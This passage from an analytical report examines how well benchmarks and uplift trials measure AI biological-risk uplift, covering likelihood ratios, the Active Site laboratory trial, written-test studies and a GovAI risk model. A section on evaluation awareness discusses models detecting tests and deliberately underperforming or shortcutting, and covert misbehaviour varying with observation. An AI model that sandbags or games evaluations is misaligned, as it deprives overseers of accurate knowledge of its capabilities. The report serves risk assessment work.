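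Small samples weaken negative results in a similar way. An uplift trial with a 40% chance of detecting a serious effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm would leave the probability at 0.21 if it found nothing. In tests for rare harmful outputs, Kaur calculates that a clean result on 520 prompts is good evidence that a model produces harmful output 0.5% of the time rather than 1%, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.07. The same result barely helps to distinguish a rate of 0.05% from 0.1%, where the likelihood ratio is 0.77.

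### Ruling risk in and ruling it out

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biological evaluations of eight AI developers. They consider a low score on these benchmarks a good sign that a model adds little risk, but call a high score "highly ambiguous". The benchmarks mostly leave out hands-on skill and access to laboratories and equipment. If a lack of either is what stops attackers, a model could answer every question correctly and still not help them much.

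Suppose a benchmark tests only knowledge. With thorough elicitation, 95% of the models that give serious uplift would score high, and so would 60% of the others, because those models have the knowledge but cannot help with the practical work. Poor elicitation would give low scores to half of the models that would otherwise score high.

| | Probability after a high score | Probability after a low score |
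|---|---|---|
| Thorough elicitation | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Poor elicitation | 0.40 | 0.24 |

A high score raises the probability from 0.30 to only 0.40, however good the elicitation was. A low score lowers it to 0.05 if the elicitation was thorough, but barely changes it otherwise. High scores are equally informative in both rows because poor elicitation here makes them rarer by the same proportion in both groups of models. The developer could make a high score more informative by testing the missing practical skills, and a low score more informative by testing the knowledge more thoroughly.

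For a low score to be reassuring, the test must also measure something that attackers need from the model. A model that could give serious uplift in some other way, such as by helping with planning, could fail the knowledge test and still be dangerous. The example allows for this in only 5% of cases. A benchmark can also overstate ability if its questions and answers were in the training data and the model has memorised them.

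As models improve, benchmarks tend to lose even their value for ruling out risk. Once 95% of harmless models score high, the same share as dangerous models, a high score has a likelihood ratio of 1 and low scores are rare. Ho and Berg found that two of the three public benchmarks developers used most often for biological risk were largely saturated by June 2025, meaning that models scored close to the maximum. The exception was the 322-question virology test, on which models outscored human experts. Ho and Berg thought this result made serious uplift more credible, but they remained sceptical of inferring uplift from multiple-choice questions.

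### Models that recognise tests

Elicitation can also fail if a model detects that it is being tested and deliberately does badly. The model could instead use that information to find a shortcut to a high score. Either would make the score a poorer guide to what the model can do for a user.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and computer tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did better than its predecessors. The scores don't measure how often the models would notice a test unprompted, or whether they would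 act on it, because the models were asked directly. Li and colleagues regard the scores as an upper bound on how well models would recognise tests unprompted, but this assumes that the models answered honestly.

Their work also includes a measured case of under-elicitation. With the same models and records, using one fixed set of questions for all models instead of the questions that worked best for each lowered the measured ability by up to 0.08.

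Some evidence suggests that models act differently when they think about being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing such thoughts made covert misbehaviour more frequent and introducing them made it less frequent. But those experiments measured how well models behaved, and a model that behaves better under observation will not necessarily hide what it knows about virology. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 openly available models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead if they don't specify which kind of awareness was involved.

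The likelihood ratio depends on how often a dangerous model would score low on purpose. Kaur notes that a positive control may not settle this. If the reference model performs as well as it can and the new model doesn't, the sensitivity measured on the reference model is too high for the new one, and a negative result is weaker evidence than calculated.

### Several tests of the same skill

Developers usually run many evaluations. If two tests err independently, meaning that an error on one doesn't make an error on the other more likely, their likelihood ratios multiply. If the second test always gives the same result as the first, it adds no information. The table uses two 80/20 tests and the same safeguard as before.

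| Relation between the tests | Likelihood ratio of two positives | Probability after two positives | Probability after two negatives | EVSI of running both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 16 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 8.0 |
| Second test copies the first half the time | 6 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 7.2 |
| Second test always copies the first | 4 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 6.4 |

Whether tests are independent matters more as their number grows. Ten positive results from independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would have a combined likelihood ratio of about a million. If all ten benchmarks measured the same skill with the same blind spots, the combined ratio would still be 4.

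Models that score high on one benchmark tend to score high on others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks of academic knowledge, coding and professional work. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and a single component accounted for 79% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the figure was 90% for five older benchmarks and 19 models.

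A second test can add information even when its results correlate highly with the first test's. Two good tests should agree somewhat because both respond to the same facts, and even the two independent 80/20 tests would have a correlation of 0.32 at a prior of 0.3. Some of the agreement that Zhu found reflects newer models doing better at everything. Zhu could also predict the score on a left-out benchmark slightly better from several factors than from one, at least with the linear methods that fitted best, so the benchmarks were not fully redundant. None of these studies looked at dangerous capability evaluations, where the dependence could be stronger or weaker. Still, a developer's ten high scores on written tests are probably much closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

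The same problem arises within a benchmark, since results on questions written from the same template tend to be correlated. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 500 questions provide about as much information as 147 independent ones. By the same logic, if an expert red-teamer tries a hundred prompts and adapts each to the last answer, they count as one trial.

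When tests share a cause of failure, negative results can lower the probability only so far. Suppose one in ten models with serious uplift would hide it in every test. However many tests the developer runs, the combined likelihood ratio of an all-negative record cannot fall below 0.1, so a probability of 0.30 cannot fall below 0.04. A probability of 0.04 is low enough to drop the safeguard in the original example, but not in the version where the harm is 1,000 and the threshold is 0.02. To reach that threshold, the developer would need evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation, or a reason to think that hiding is rarer than one in ten.

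### Mapping benchmark scores to risk factors

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI get around the missing likelihoods by asking experts for the risk factors directly. They developed the method on cyberattacks, and it works roughly as follows:

1. For each factor, such as the chance of completing one step of an attack, the modellers choose the benchmark whose tasks are most relevant to it.
2. They rank the tasks by difficulty and pick about five that cover the range.
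3. For each of these tasks, experts suppose that it is the hardest one a model can reliably solve, and estimate the factor for an attacker with access to that model.
4. The experts discuss their estimates and revise them. The modellers combine the revised estimates and interpolate between them to get a curve.

Anyone with a new model's benchmark results can then read the factor off the curve. For example, experts might estimate a 20% chance of completing a step with a model that solves only the easiest task, 30% with one that solves tasks up to the middle one, and 50% with one that solves them all.

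In Bayesian terms, the experts are giving a posterior estimate, which already combines their prior and their likelihoods. Experts may find this easier than judging how probable a score would be under each hypothesis. But the curve does not show how strongly they believed in their answer before they considered the benchmark, so a reader who disagrees with their prior cannot replace it, and there is no clear way to add a second piece of evidence, such as a red-teaming result.

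The method also assumes that a model able to solve a hard task can solve all the easier ones, and that experts can infer from a few tasks what else the model could do for an attacker. Each factor depends on a single benchmark. In future, Murray and colleagues want to combine several benchmarks into one underlying measure of capability, which would also be a way to handle the correlations between them.

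The most important assumption is that the scores are accurate. If under-elicitation reduces the estimate of each of four factors to two thirds of its true value, their product will be about a fifth of the true risk. Murray and colleagues do not include this possibility in their estimates, but they expect that if they did, the probability of under-elicitation "would dominate any other parameter". Under-elicitation would affect every factor based on a test at once, so the errors would not average out.

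Eliciting the curves for one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also tried using language models to simulate cybersecurity experts. When the simulated experts used each of two benchmarks of similar skills to estimate the same AI system's uplift, the two estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. Their estimates also closely followed the trend of one of two groups of human experts. This agreement shows that the estimates are consistent, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

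A better check would be to predict the results of uplift trials from the curves before anyone runs the trials. Murray and colleagues hope to do this for cyber misuse, and Touzet and colleagues list validated mappings from laboratory evaluations to real-world risk among their research priorities. Until someone does this, a risk estimate based on benchmark scores mostly reflects what the experts believe about the benchmarks.

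## What uplift trials and benchmarks have shown

The largest uplift trial so far in a physical laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research non-profit, gave 153 novices tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. AI made no significant difference to how many completed the main tasks. Around the same time, novices using the same generation of models did far better on written biology tests than novices without AI, and sometimes better than experts.

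### The Active Site trial

Most participants were undergraduates, and about half came from a biological field. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI systems and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Both groups had four hours of training in using language models, followed by 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and the tasks used harmless materials.

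In the trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the researchers registered in advance that their main outcome would be success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know whether each came from the AI group or the internet group. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group succeeded at all three tasks.

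| Task | AI group | Internet group | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a pipette accurately | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

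The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, but each interval includes 1, so none of these differences is significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and the AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the internet group. That difference is significant, but the researchers did not adjust for making several comparisons.

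Counting only successes and failures is a crude measure when most people fail, so the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. A statistical model put the probability that AI helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

The researchers also pooled all five tasks in another model and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because it was unplanned and prompted by how few people had succeeded. However, the data on partial progress also suggest that AI helps.

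### What the null result rules out

A trial can find no significant difference because there is no uplift or because the trial is too small to detect it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Its result is therefore weak evidence against a small uplift.

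The result is much stronger evidence against a large uplift. Suppose an analyst began with flat priors, treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely in each group. The table shows how four successes out of 77 in one group and five out of 76 in the other would change the analyst's probabilities.

| Uplift in completing the core tasks | Probability before the trial | Probability after the trial |
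|---|---|---|
| More than 0 | 50% | 36% |
| At least 2 percentage points | 48% | 19% |
| At least 5 percentage points | 45% | 6% |
| At least 10 percentage points | 41% | 0.4% |

The last row does not depend much on the flat priors, which few people would hold. An analyst could instead start from the median forecasts of the experts and forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed, 12% without AI and 27% with it, and give them as much weight as data on ten participants in each group. The probability of an uplift of at least 10 points would still fall to about 1%. The trial's 95% interval for the difference, from −9.9 to 6.9 points, also excludes an uplift that large.

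If a developer had decided beforehand that only an uplift of at least 10 points would justify an expensive safeguard, the trial would almost settle the question for these models under these conditions. If the threshold were 2 points, the uplift would still have a one-in-five chance of exceeding it, and the developer might well want the safeguard anyway. Reports of a "null result" rarely mention a threshold, so readers cannot tell which case applies.

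Parry and colleagues also report that respondents' forecasts of biological risk converged after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. This suggests that respondents found the trial at least somewhat informative, though some of the convergence may have come from people moving towards the group.

### The limits of the trial

All of these probabilities concern uplift under the trial's conditions. A real attempt would differ in ways that could make the uplift larger or smaller.

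The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. It also simplified some tasks and tested them separately, so participants did not have to carry their own work from one to the next. AI might help more with the planning that the trial omitted than with the practical work it included. But an attacker might fail at an omitted stage whatever advice was available.

Participants were paid by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, and were not allowed to study the tasks outside the sessions. An attacker could be more determined or better trained. Experienced people may also get more out of an AI system, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. The researchers found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI, but they could test this only on the task of growing cells, and only among people who were all near-novices.

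It is also hard to guess what would have happened if the trial had run longer than eight weeks. The AI group was faster at growing cells, so the internet group might have caught up. But the AI group was further along in most of the tasks it had not finished, and some of its members might have gone on to succeed.

The models were from mid-2025, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks. The researchers warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill in using them will improve.

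### From one task to a chain of tasks

An attack requires several steps. Extending the estimate for a typical task to a whole attack by multiplication assumes that the gains at each step multiply, which may not hold. Under that assumption, if AI made success 1.4 times as likely at each of five steps, an attacker would be about five times as likely to complete all of them.

The uncertainty multiplies too. If the errors for each step were independent, some would cancel, and the 95% interval for the whole chain would run from about 1.3 to 22. If the same error affected every step, the interval would run from 0.74⁵ to 2.62⁵, or about 0.2 to 120. The right interval is probably between these two, because part of the uncertainty is about how much AI helps on average, which is the same for all the steps, and part is about how much its effect varies from one task to another.

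The trial's result for the three core tasks makes a fivefold gain look unlikely. A factor of 1.4 at each of them would give a factor of about 2.7 overall, which is above the upper limits of both of the researchers' estimates. They observed a ratio of 0.79 (upper limit 2.62), and their pooled model, which used data from all five tasks, estimated 1.32 for the core tasks (upper limit 2.35).

One reason for the gap is that AI did not help equally with every task. The AI group was slightly worse at assembling DNA. Multiplying the observed ratios gives only 1.6 for the three core tasks and 2.7 for all five.

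A second reason is that people who succeeded at one task tended to succeed at the others. If success at each core task had been independent of success at the others in the internet group, about 1.2% of its members, or roughly one person, would have completed all three, but five did. Multiplying ratios is valid only if each ratio measures how much AI helps the people who have already completed the earlier steps. Some of the people AI helped to grow cells would still have failed to assemble DNA, so helping them did not change the overall result.

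The result for the core tasks is imprecise. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that, with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could change the outcome. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, at 7.8% against 6.6%. The result is therefore more useful as an upper limit on the effect than as an estimate of it.

Modelers also have to convert a ratio into percentage points before using it in a risk model. A fivefold gain adds 26 percentage points if people would otherwise succeed 6.6% of the time, but less than half a point if they would otherwise succeed 0.1% of the time.

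### What the transcripts add

The trial's results could mean that novices lack practical skill that no chatbot can give them, or that the chatbots gave them bad advice. Researchers at SecureBio and the think tank RAND looked for the answer in the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, and published their findings in November 2026 as *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans).

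The analysis concentrated on DNA assembly, where the AI group did worse than the internet group. Before any practical work, participants had to choose the right components and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The trial had recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct components. Only 12 of them completed the task, so practical skill looked like the main obstacle.

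But many of the 56 had requested several components, only some of which were correct. According to the notebooks, 27 people in the AI group used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 whose plan could have worked. The 12 who succeeded were 21% of the 56 but 41% of these 29.

Bad advice therefore explains part of the failure, but how much is uncertain, because people with a workable plan were probably more capable in other ways too. If all 60 people who requested materials had had a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% in the internet group. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether those with the wrong plan would have failed in the laboratory anyway.

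Better advice on assembling DNA would, by itself, have had a limited effect on the main outcome. Only 14 people in the AI group produced a virus, so with everything else unchanged, at most 14 could have completed all three core tasks. That would have been 18% of the group, nearly 12 percentage points above the internet group. Even perfect advice could therefore have raised the uplift above 10 points only if almost everyone who produced the virus had also completed the other tasks.

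Other evidence from the trial suggests that participants often got poor answers. Joe Torres, one of the researchers who ran it, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Over the eight weeks, people in the AI group came to think less of its help, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

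### The same generation of models on written tests

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on tasks that involved no laboratory work. Ten people without a scientific background worked on written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one computing task each, with or without AI. Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest tasks.

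AI increased novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy was about 3.5 times as high. Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of eight sets of tasks, and better than experts on three of the four sets that experts had also taken.

The Virology Capabilities Test, the best-known of these sets, consists of practical laboratory questions written by virologists. A question can have several correct answers, and a response has to identify all of them.

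| Who took the test | Average score |
|---|---|
| Novices with only the internet | 5% |
| Experts with the internet but no AI | 22% |
| Novices with mid-2025 models | 28% |
| Newer models on their own | 55% to 61% |

The first three figures come from Zhang and colleagues, and the last comes from the Hindustan Times. They are only roughly comparable, since the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the newer models came out after the study. Scores have continued to rise. SecureBio, which developed the test, reports that an unreleased 2026 model beat every expert in one of its comparisons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an expert average of 21.1% on the questions without images and ranks Beam among the best performers. It also says the test measures knowledge relevant to risk rather than the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

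The written study also has weaknesses. Ten people is a very small sample, even though each answered many questions. Most of those doing the written tasks were hourly staff who got no reward for good answers. They had little reason to cheat, as the study points out, but also little reason to search hard when they had only the internet.

AI helped on every set of tasks except a long virology exercise, where the average score was 53% with AI and 58% without. The study's explanation is that both groups had the scientific paper on which the exercise was based. If that is right, some of the gain on other tasks came from AI helping people find information, and the gain would be smaller for someone who already had the right source. An error in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected this exercise, so it is weak evidence either way.

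### Developers' own trials

Developers have run uplift trials too, usually on a much smaller scale. Zhang and colleagues describe trials that Anthropic ran in 2025 on Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, in which novices worked with a model over an extended period. Anthropic found notable uplift on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Earlier uplift studies typically had only eight to ten participants.

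With so few participants, even a large difference can easily be due to chance. Suppose four of five people with AI succeed, but only one of five without it. If AI made no difference and five of the ten were going to succeed anyway, random assignment would produce a split at least this favourable to AI about 10% of the time. Graded scores contain more information than success or failure, so a small trial that uses them can do somewhat better, but differences between individuals would still strongly affect the result.

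Larger trials are difficult to organise. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation that had a researcher on the Active Site trial, says that the trial took more than a year of work by a team of four. It considers the shortage of people who can run such studies a bigger obstacle than a lack of money.

As of early November 2026, no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. The closest evidence is the transcript analysis, which found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants and give better answers to badly written questions. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift. This is reasonable, but they tested the models' advice, not whether novices could act on it.

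### Why the written tests and the laboratory disagree

Both studies used mostly mid-2025 models from the same three companies, so newer models can't explain the difference in results. Safeguards can't explain it either. The laboratory trial removed the classifiers, and although the written study left safeguards in place, nearly 90% of its participants who had AI gave no sign of having trouble with them.

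AI made novices about 3.5 times as accurate on written questions, but only an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task. The gap probably has several causes.

Novices do not get the full benefit of a model's ability. On a molecular biology test in the written study, models alone scored 49%, but novices using AI scored 25%. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the information needed to answer them. A novice with a failed experiment has to work out which details matter, describe them, and judge whether the answer makes sense. About 40% of the AI group in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image, even though many laboratory problems are easier to show than to describe.

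People in the AI group who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This could mean that further use helped little, or that people who were struggling asked more questions.

Practical skill also matters, since most participants who had a workable plan for assembling DNA still failed. The tests also treat partial success differently. Answering half of a set of written questions correctly earns a score of 50%, but completing only half the steps of a laboratory task counts as failure. AI could therefore help people get further through a task without much changing how many finish it, which is roughly what happened in the trial.

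### What benchmarks are worth

According to the science newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), SecureBio defends benchmarks as one level in a hierarchy of evidence about biological risk, with uplift trials providing stronger but slower evidence. A benchmark can be rerun on each new model, including before release, when a developer can still act on the result. SecureBio accepts that benchmarks have flaws, including under-elicitation, but argues that waiting for more certain evidence also carries risk, since a missed danger is worse than a false alarm.

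Sceptics such as Ho and Berg argue that benchmarks don't measure the obstacles that stop attackers, and the Active Site trial supported this view. Models that outscored virologists on a written test did not noticeably help novices complete the core tasks. A developer estimating uplift from the written scores would have expected a far larger effect.

The transcript analysis weakens the sceptics' case but doesn't refute it. About half of the people who attempted the task failed at choosing components and a method, which is a skill that a benchmark can test. If models have since become reliable at it, their benchmark scores should now be a better guide to uplift on that task. It also matters who produced the evidence. SecureBio builds and runs such benchmarks, and its staff contributed to both the transcript analysis and the written study. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund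 the laboratory trial, although the researchers say funders had no authority over its design.

Newer benchmarks are designed to resemble laboratory work more closely. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories and asked AI agents which experiment to do next. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. This is a company's own benchmark with a single run per task, but it suggests that the models still lack some of the judgement that a novice would need from them. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because images chosen for papers may be less ambiguous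 than what people see in a laboratory.

Harder questions can also keep a benchmark useful for comparing models. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many existing tasks no longer provide information about new models, but a harder group still distinguishes between them. Recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks.

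Benchmarks are a reasonable way to decide which models need a closer look. They are much less useful for estimating the size of the uplift, because the only large trial found an effect several times smaller than the written tests suggested. One trial is not enough to tell whether that gap is stable. It may have narrowed if 2026 models give better advice and novices can follow it. But if practical skill is now the main obstacle, written scores could keep rising with little effect on what novices achieve in the laboratory.

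## How far a perfect measurement of uplift would narrow total risk

Even if better trials let a developer measure exactly how much its AI model helps novices in the laboratory, total risk would still depend on intent and severity. Righetti's model of bioterrorism is detailed enough to roughly estimate how much uncertainty would remain. On his figures, learning whether an AI model crosses a worrying threshold would remove about a quarter of the log variance of expected deaths, and the 90% interval would still span more than two orders of magnitude.

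### The GovAI model

The model covers one kind of attack, in which an individual or a group of up to five people makes a known virus and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. It leaves out states, larger organisations and weapons that don't spread from person to person, so Righetti suggests treating the results as a lower bound on biological risk. He multiplies six parameters for each of three groups: about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million science graduates and 200 million other people who could afford to try. These are his estimates for science graduates without help from AI:

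| Parameter | Estimate | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 20 million | 10 to 40 million | Statistics on degrees and wealth |
| Laboratory success | 1% | 0.1% to 4% | Expert surveys |
| Operational success | 26% | 10% to 70% | Past terrorist plots, human-error rates, a survey |
| Intent, per million people per year | 0.03 | 0.003 to 0.3 | Past plots and other rare violence |
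| Take-off, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 10% to 40% | Private conversations with experts |
| Severity, deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 100,000 to 10 million | Natural epidemics |

Laboratory success, operational success and take-off together correspond to the chance of success in the four-factor model. Operational success covers everything outside the laboratory that could stop an attack, including the police.

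The estimate of laboratory success depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti concludes from past plots and a survey of 46 experts and 22 forecasters that roughly half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. The median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months and 7% after a year. About 85% of expected successes therefore come from the minority who persist for at least six months. To raise the overall success rate much, an AI system would have to help people succeed within three to six months, before most give up.

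Intent was harder to estimate. Past biological plots suggest about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates per year. Assassination attempts on American presidents, which Righetti uses as a rough comparison, suggest 0.1. Survey answers ranged from 0.01 to 100. Public records omit some plots that the plotters abandoned or the police kept quiet. For one toxin, some of the experts he interviewed thought the true number of American cases was more than thirty times the public count.

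The model's results tables label operational success as the share of people who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", but in the text and calculations it is the share who succeed. The value for science graduates is also inconsistent, at 26% in the results tables, 33% in the summary and 50% in the text.

The point values also don't multiply to the published medians. Multiplying them for each group and adding the results gives about 4,000 deaths a year, twice the published median of 2,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic is almost right, at 0.16% instead of 0.15%, so the discrepancy must come from severity. The figure of 2.5 million deaths is close to the mean of a lognormal distribution with that interval, which would have a median of 1 million.

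### The AI Lab and Ops Coach scenario

Righetti then considers a scenario he calls "AI Lab & Ops Coach", in which an AI system meets two conditions that trials could test. The system would enable another 10% of science graduates to make a virus in a laboratory within three months, and would help them write attack plans that judges from the national security community rate as satisfactory. He estimates the risk before the developer adds any safeguards.

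| | Without AI help | In the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| People who could succeed | 89,000 [23,000 to 405,000] | 981,000 [206,000 to 4.9 million] |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% [0.02% to 1.4%] | 1.05% [0.15% to 12.75%] |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 [146 to 35,000] | 14,000 [1,200 to 305,000] |

The median number of deaths rises sevenfold, but both intervals are about 2.4 orders of magnitude wide, and both include the range from 1,200 to 35,000 deaths a year.

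Righetti subtracts one median from the other to get 12,000 additional deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion. Since total risk is a mean, the difference in medians probably understates AI-added risk. If both distributions are lognormal, their means are about 8,000 and 58,000, and AI-added risk is about 50,000 deaths a year.

The sevenfold rise also includes changes that the laboratory trial would not measure. He assumes that a system this capable would double the success rate of people with doctorates and raise that of the third group tenfold. He also doubles intent outside the group with doctorates, on the view that more people would try if they expected to succeed. He leaves operational success unchanged, because the people who newly succeed in the laboratory would be less able on average, and he assumes that this roughly cancels the help with planning. The point values in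 his results tables show how much each assumption contributes:

| Changes included | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 1 |
| Laboratory success of science graduates rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% | 2.9 |
| Laboratory success of the other two groups also rises | 0.69% | 4.2 |
| Intent also doubles among people without doctorates | 1.14% | 7.0 |

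The 10-point rise that sets the scenario's threshold therefore multiplies the risk by about three. The increase isn't elevenfold because, without AI, people with doctorates account for nearly three quarters of the risk in this model. They are few, but they are much more likely to succeed, and Righetti thinks they are ten times as likely to try.

### What learning about the threshold would do to the interval

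Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model meets the scenario's conditions, and an evaluation then settles the question. The following calculation uses Righetti's intervals to illustrate what the developer would learn, but the result is not one of his findings.

Before the evaluation, the log variance has two parts. One comes from not knowing which case applies, and the other is the uncertainty within each case. The evaluation removes only the first part:

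Share removed = p(1 − p)d² / [p(1 − p)d² + v]

Here p is the prior probability that the model meets the conditions, d is the distance between the two medians in orders of magnitude, and v is the average log variance within the two cases. A sevenfold rise makes d 0.85, so the first part is 0.25 × 0.85² ≈ 0.18. The 90% intervals within the two cases span about 2.4 orders, which makes v 0.53. The evaluation therefore removes 0.18/0.71, or about 25%, of the log variance and narrows the 90% interval from about 2.8 orders to 2.4.

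A 50/50 prior is about the most favourable assumption for the evaluation. If the developer put the probability at 10%, the evaluation would remove only 11% of the uncertainty on average, because the developer would already be fairly sure of the answer. The calculation also assumes that the developer would learn about the whole sevenfold rise. If the developer learned only about the laboratory success of science graduates, and the calculation left out the other assumptions, the share removed would be about 9%.

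An evaluation could also distinguish between more than two scenarios. In a further scenario, AI also helps people identify viruses likely to cause an epidemic. Righetti raises the chance of take-off from 20% to 30% and severity from 2.5 million to 10 million deaths, which brings expected deaths to 52,000 a year [4,000 to 985,000]. If a developer considered the baseline and the two scenarios equally likely, learning which one applied would remove about 39% of the log variance. This is more than the gain from distinguishing only two scenarios, because the added capability changes how bad an epidemic would be, but the remaining interval would still be about 2.4 orders of magnitude wide.

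### What the reviewers' answers imply

Six experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model in March and April 2025. They read a draft with Righetti's reasoning, gave their own intervals for every parameter, and saw what these implied for total risk. They could then give a final overall estimate that differed from the model's result, and could revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. Righetti acknowledges that showing them his estimates may have anchored them.

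The same calculation, again with a 50/50 prior, gives a smaller share for the reviewers:

| Whose estimates | Deaths a year without AI help | Deaths a year in the scenario | Share of log variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 2,000 [146 to 35,000] | 14,000 [1,200 to 305,000] | 25% |
| All eleven reviewers | 2,000 [100 to 68,000] | 8,000 [550 to 250,000] | 12% |
| The six experts | 5,000 [58 to 237,000] | 7,000 [500 to 550,000] | 0.5% |

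The reviewers gave wider intervals and expected AI to make less difference. The second reason matters more, because with their intervals and a sevenfold rise, the share would still be about 20%. Their comments partly explain the smaller rise. One reviewer did not see an AI solving the technical problems for a lone attacker. Three considered raising intent but decided this was too speculative.

The figure for the six experts is too fragile to take literally. Their median chance of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6% a year, while their median for deaths rose by only 40%. A person who gave both answers would have to expect epidemics to become less deadly. The mismatch is probably because Righetti takes the median separately for each question, so the two medians may come from different experts. If deaths also tripled, the evaluation would remove about 5% of the log variance. Using the midpoints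 of the experts' intervals on a log scale instead of their medians gives 9%.

Group medians also hide disagreement. If three reviewers gave intervals that were each two orders of magnitude wide, with medians of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 deaths, the median lower and upper bounds would both come from the middle reviewer. The group's interval would then be two orders of magnitude wide, with a log variance of 0.37. Weighting the three reviewers equally would give a log variance of 1.04. Some of the actual reviewers' intervals did not overlap, so a decision-maker who takes all of them seriously should be more uncertain than the medians suggest. Knowing about the threshold would then remove a smaller share of the uncertainty, unless the reviewers who expected the most deaths also expected AI to make the most difference.

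### Where the uncertainty comes from

The calculations so far treat uplift as a yes-or-no question. To show how much an exact measurement could narrow the estimate of total risk, the risk from one group, science graduates without AI help, is modelled in the table as a product of six independent lognormal factors, using the intervals given earlier. The shares are again illustrative and not Righetti's own.

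| Parameter | Width in orders of magnitude | Share of log variance |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 0.6 | 3% |
| Laboratory success | 1.6 | 21% |
| Operational success | 0.8 | 6% |
| Intent | 2.0 | 33% |
| Take-off | 0.6 | 3% |
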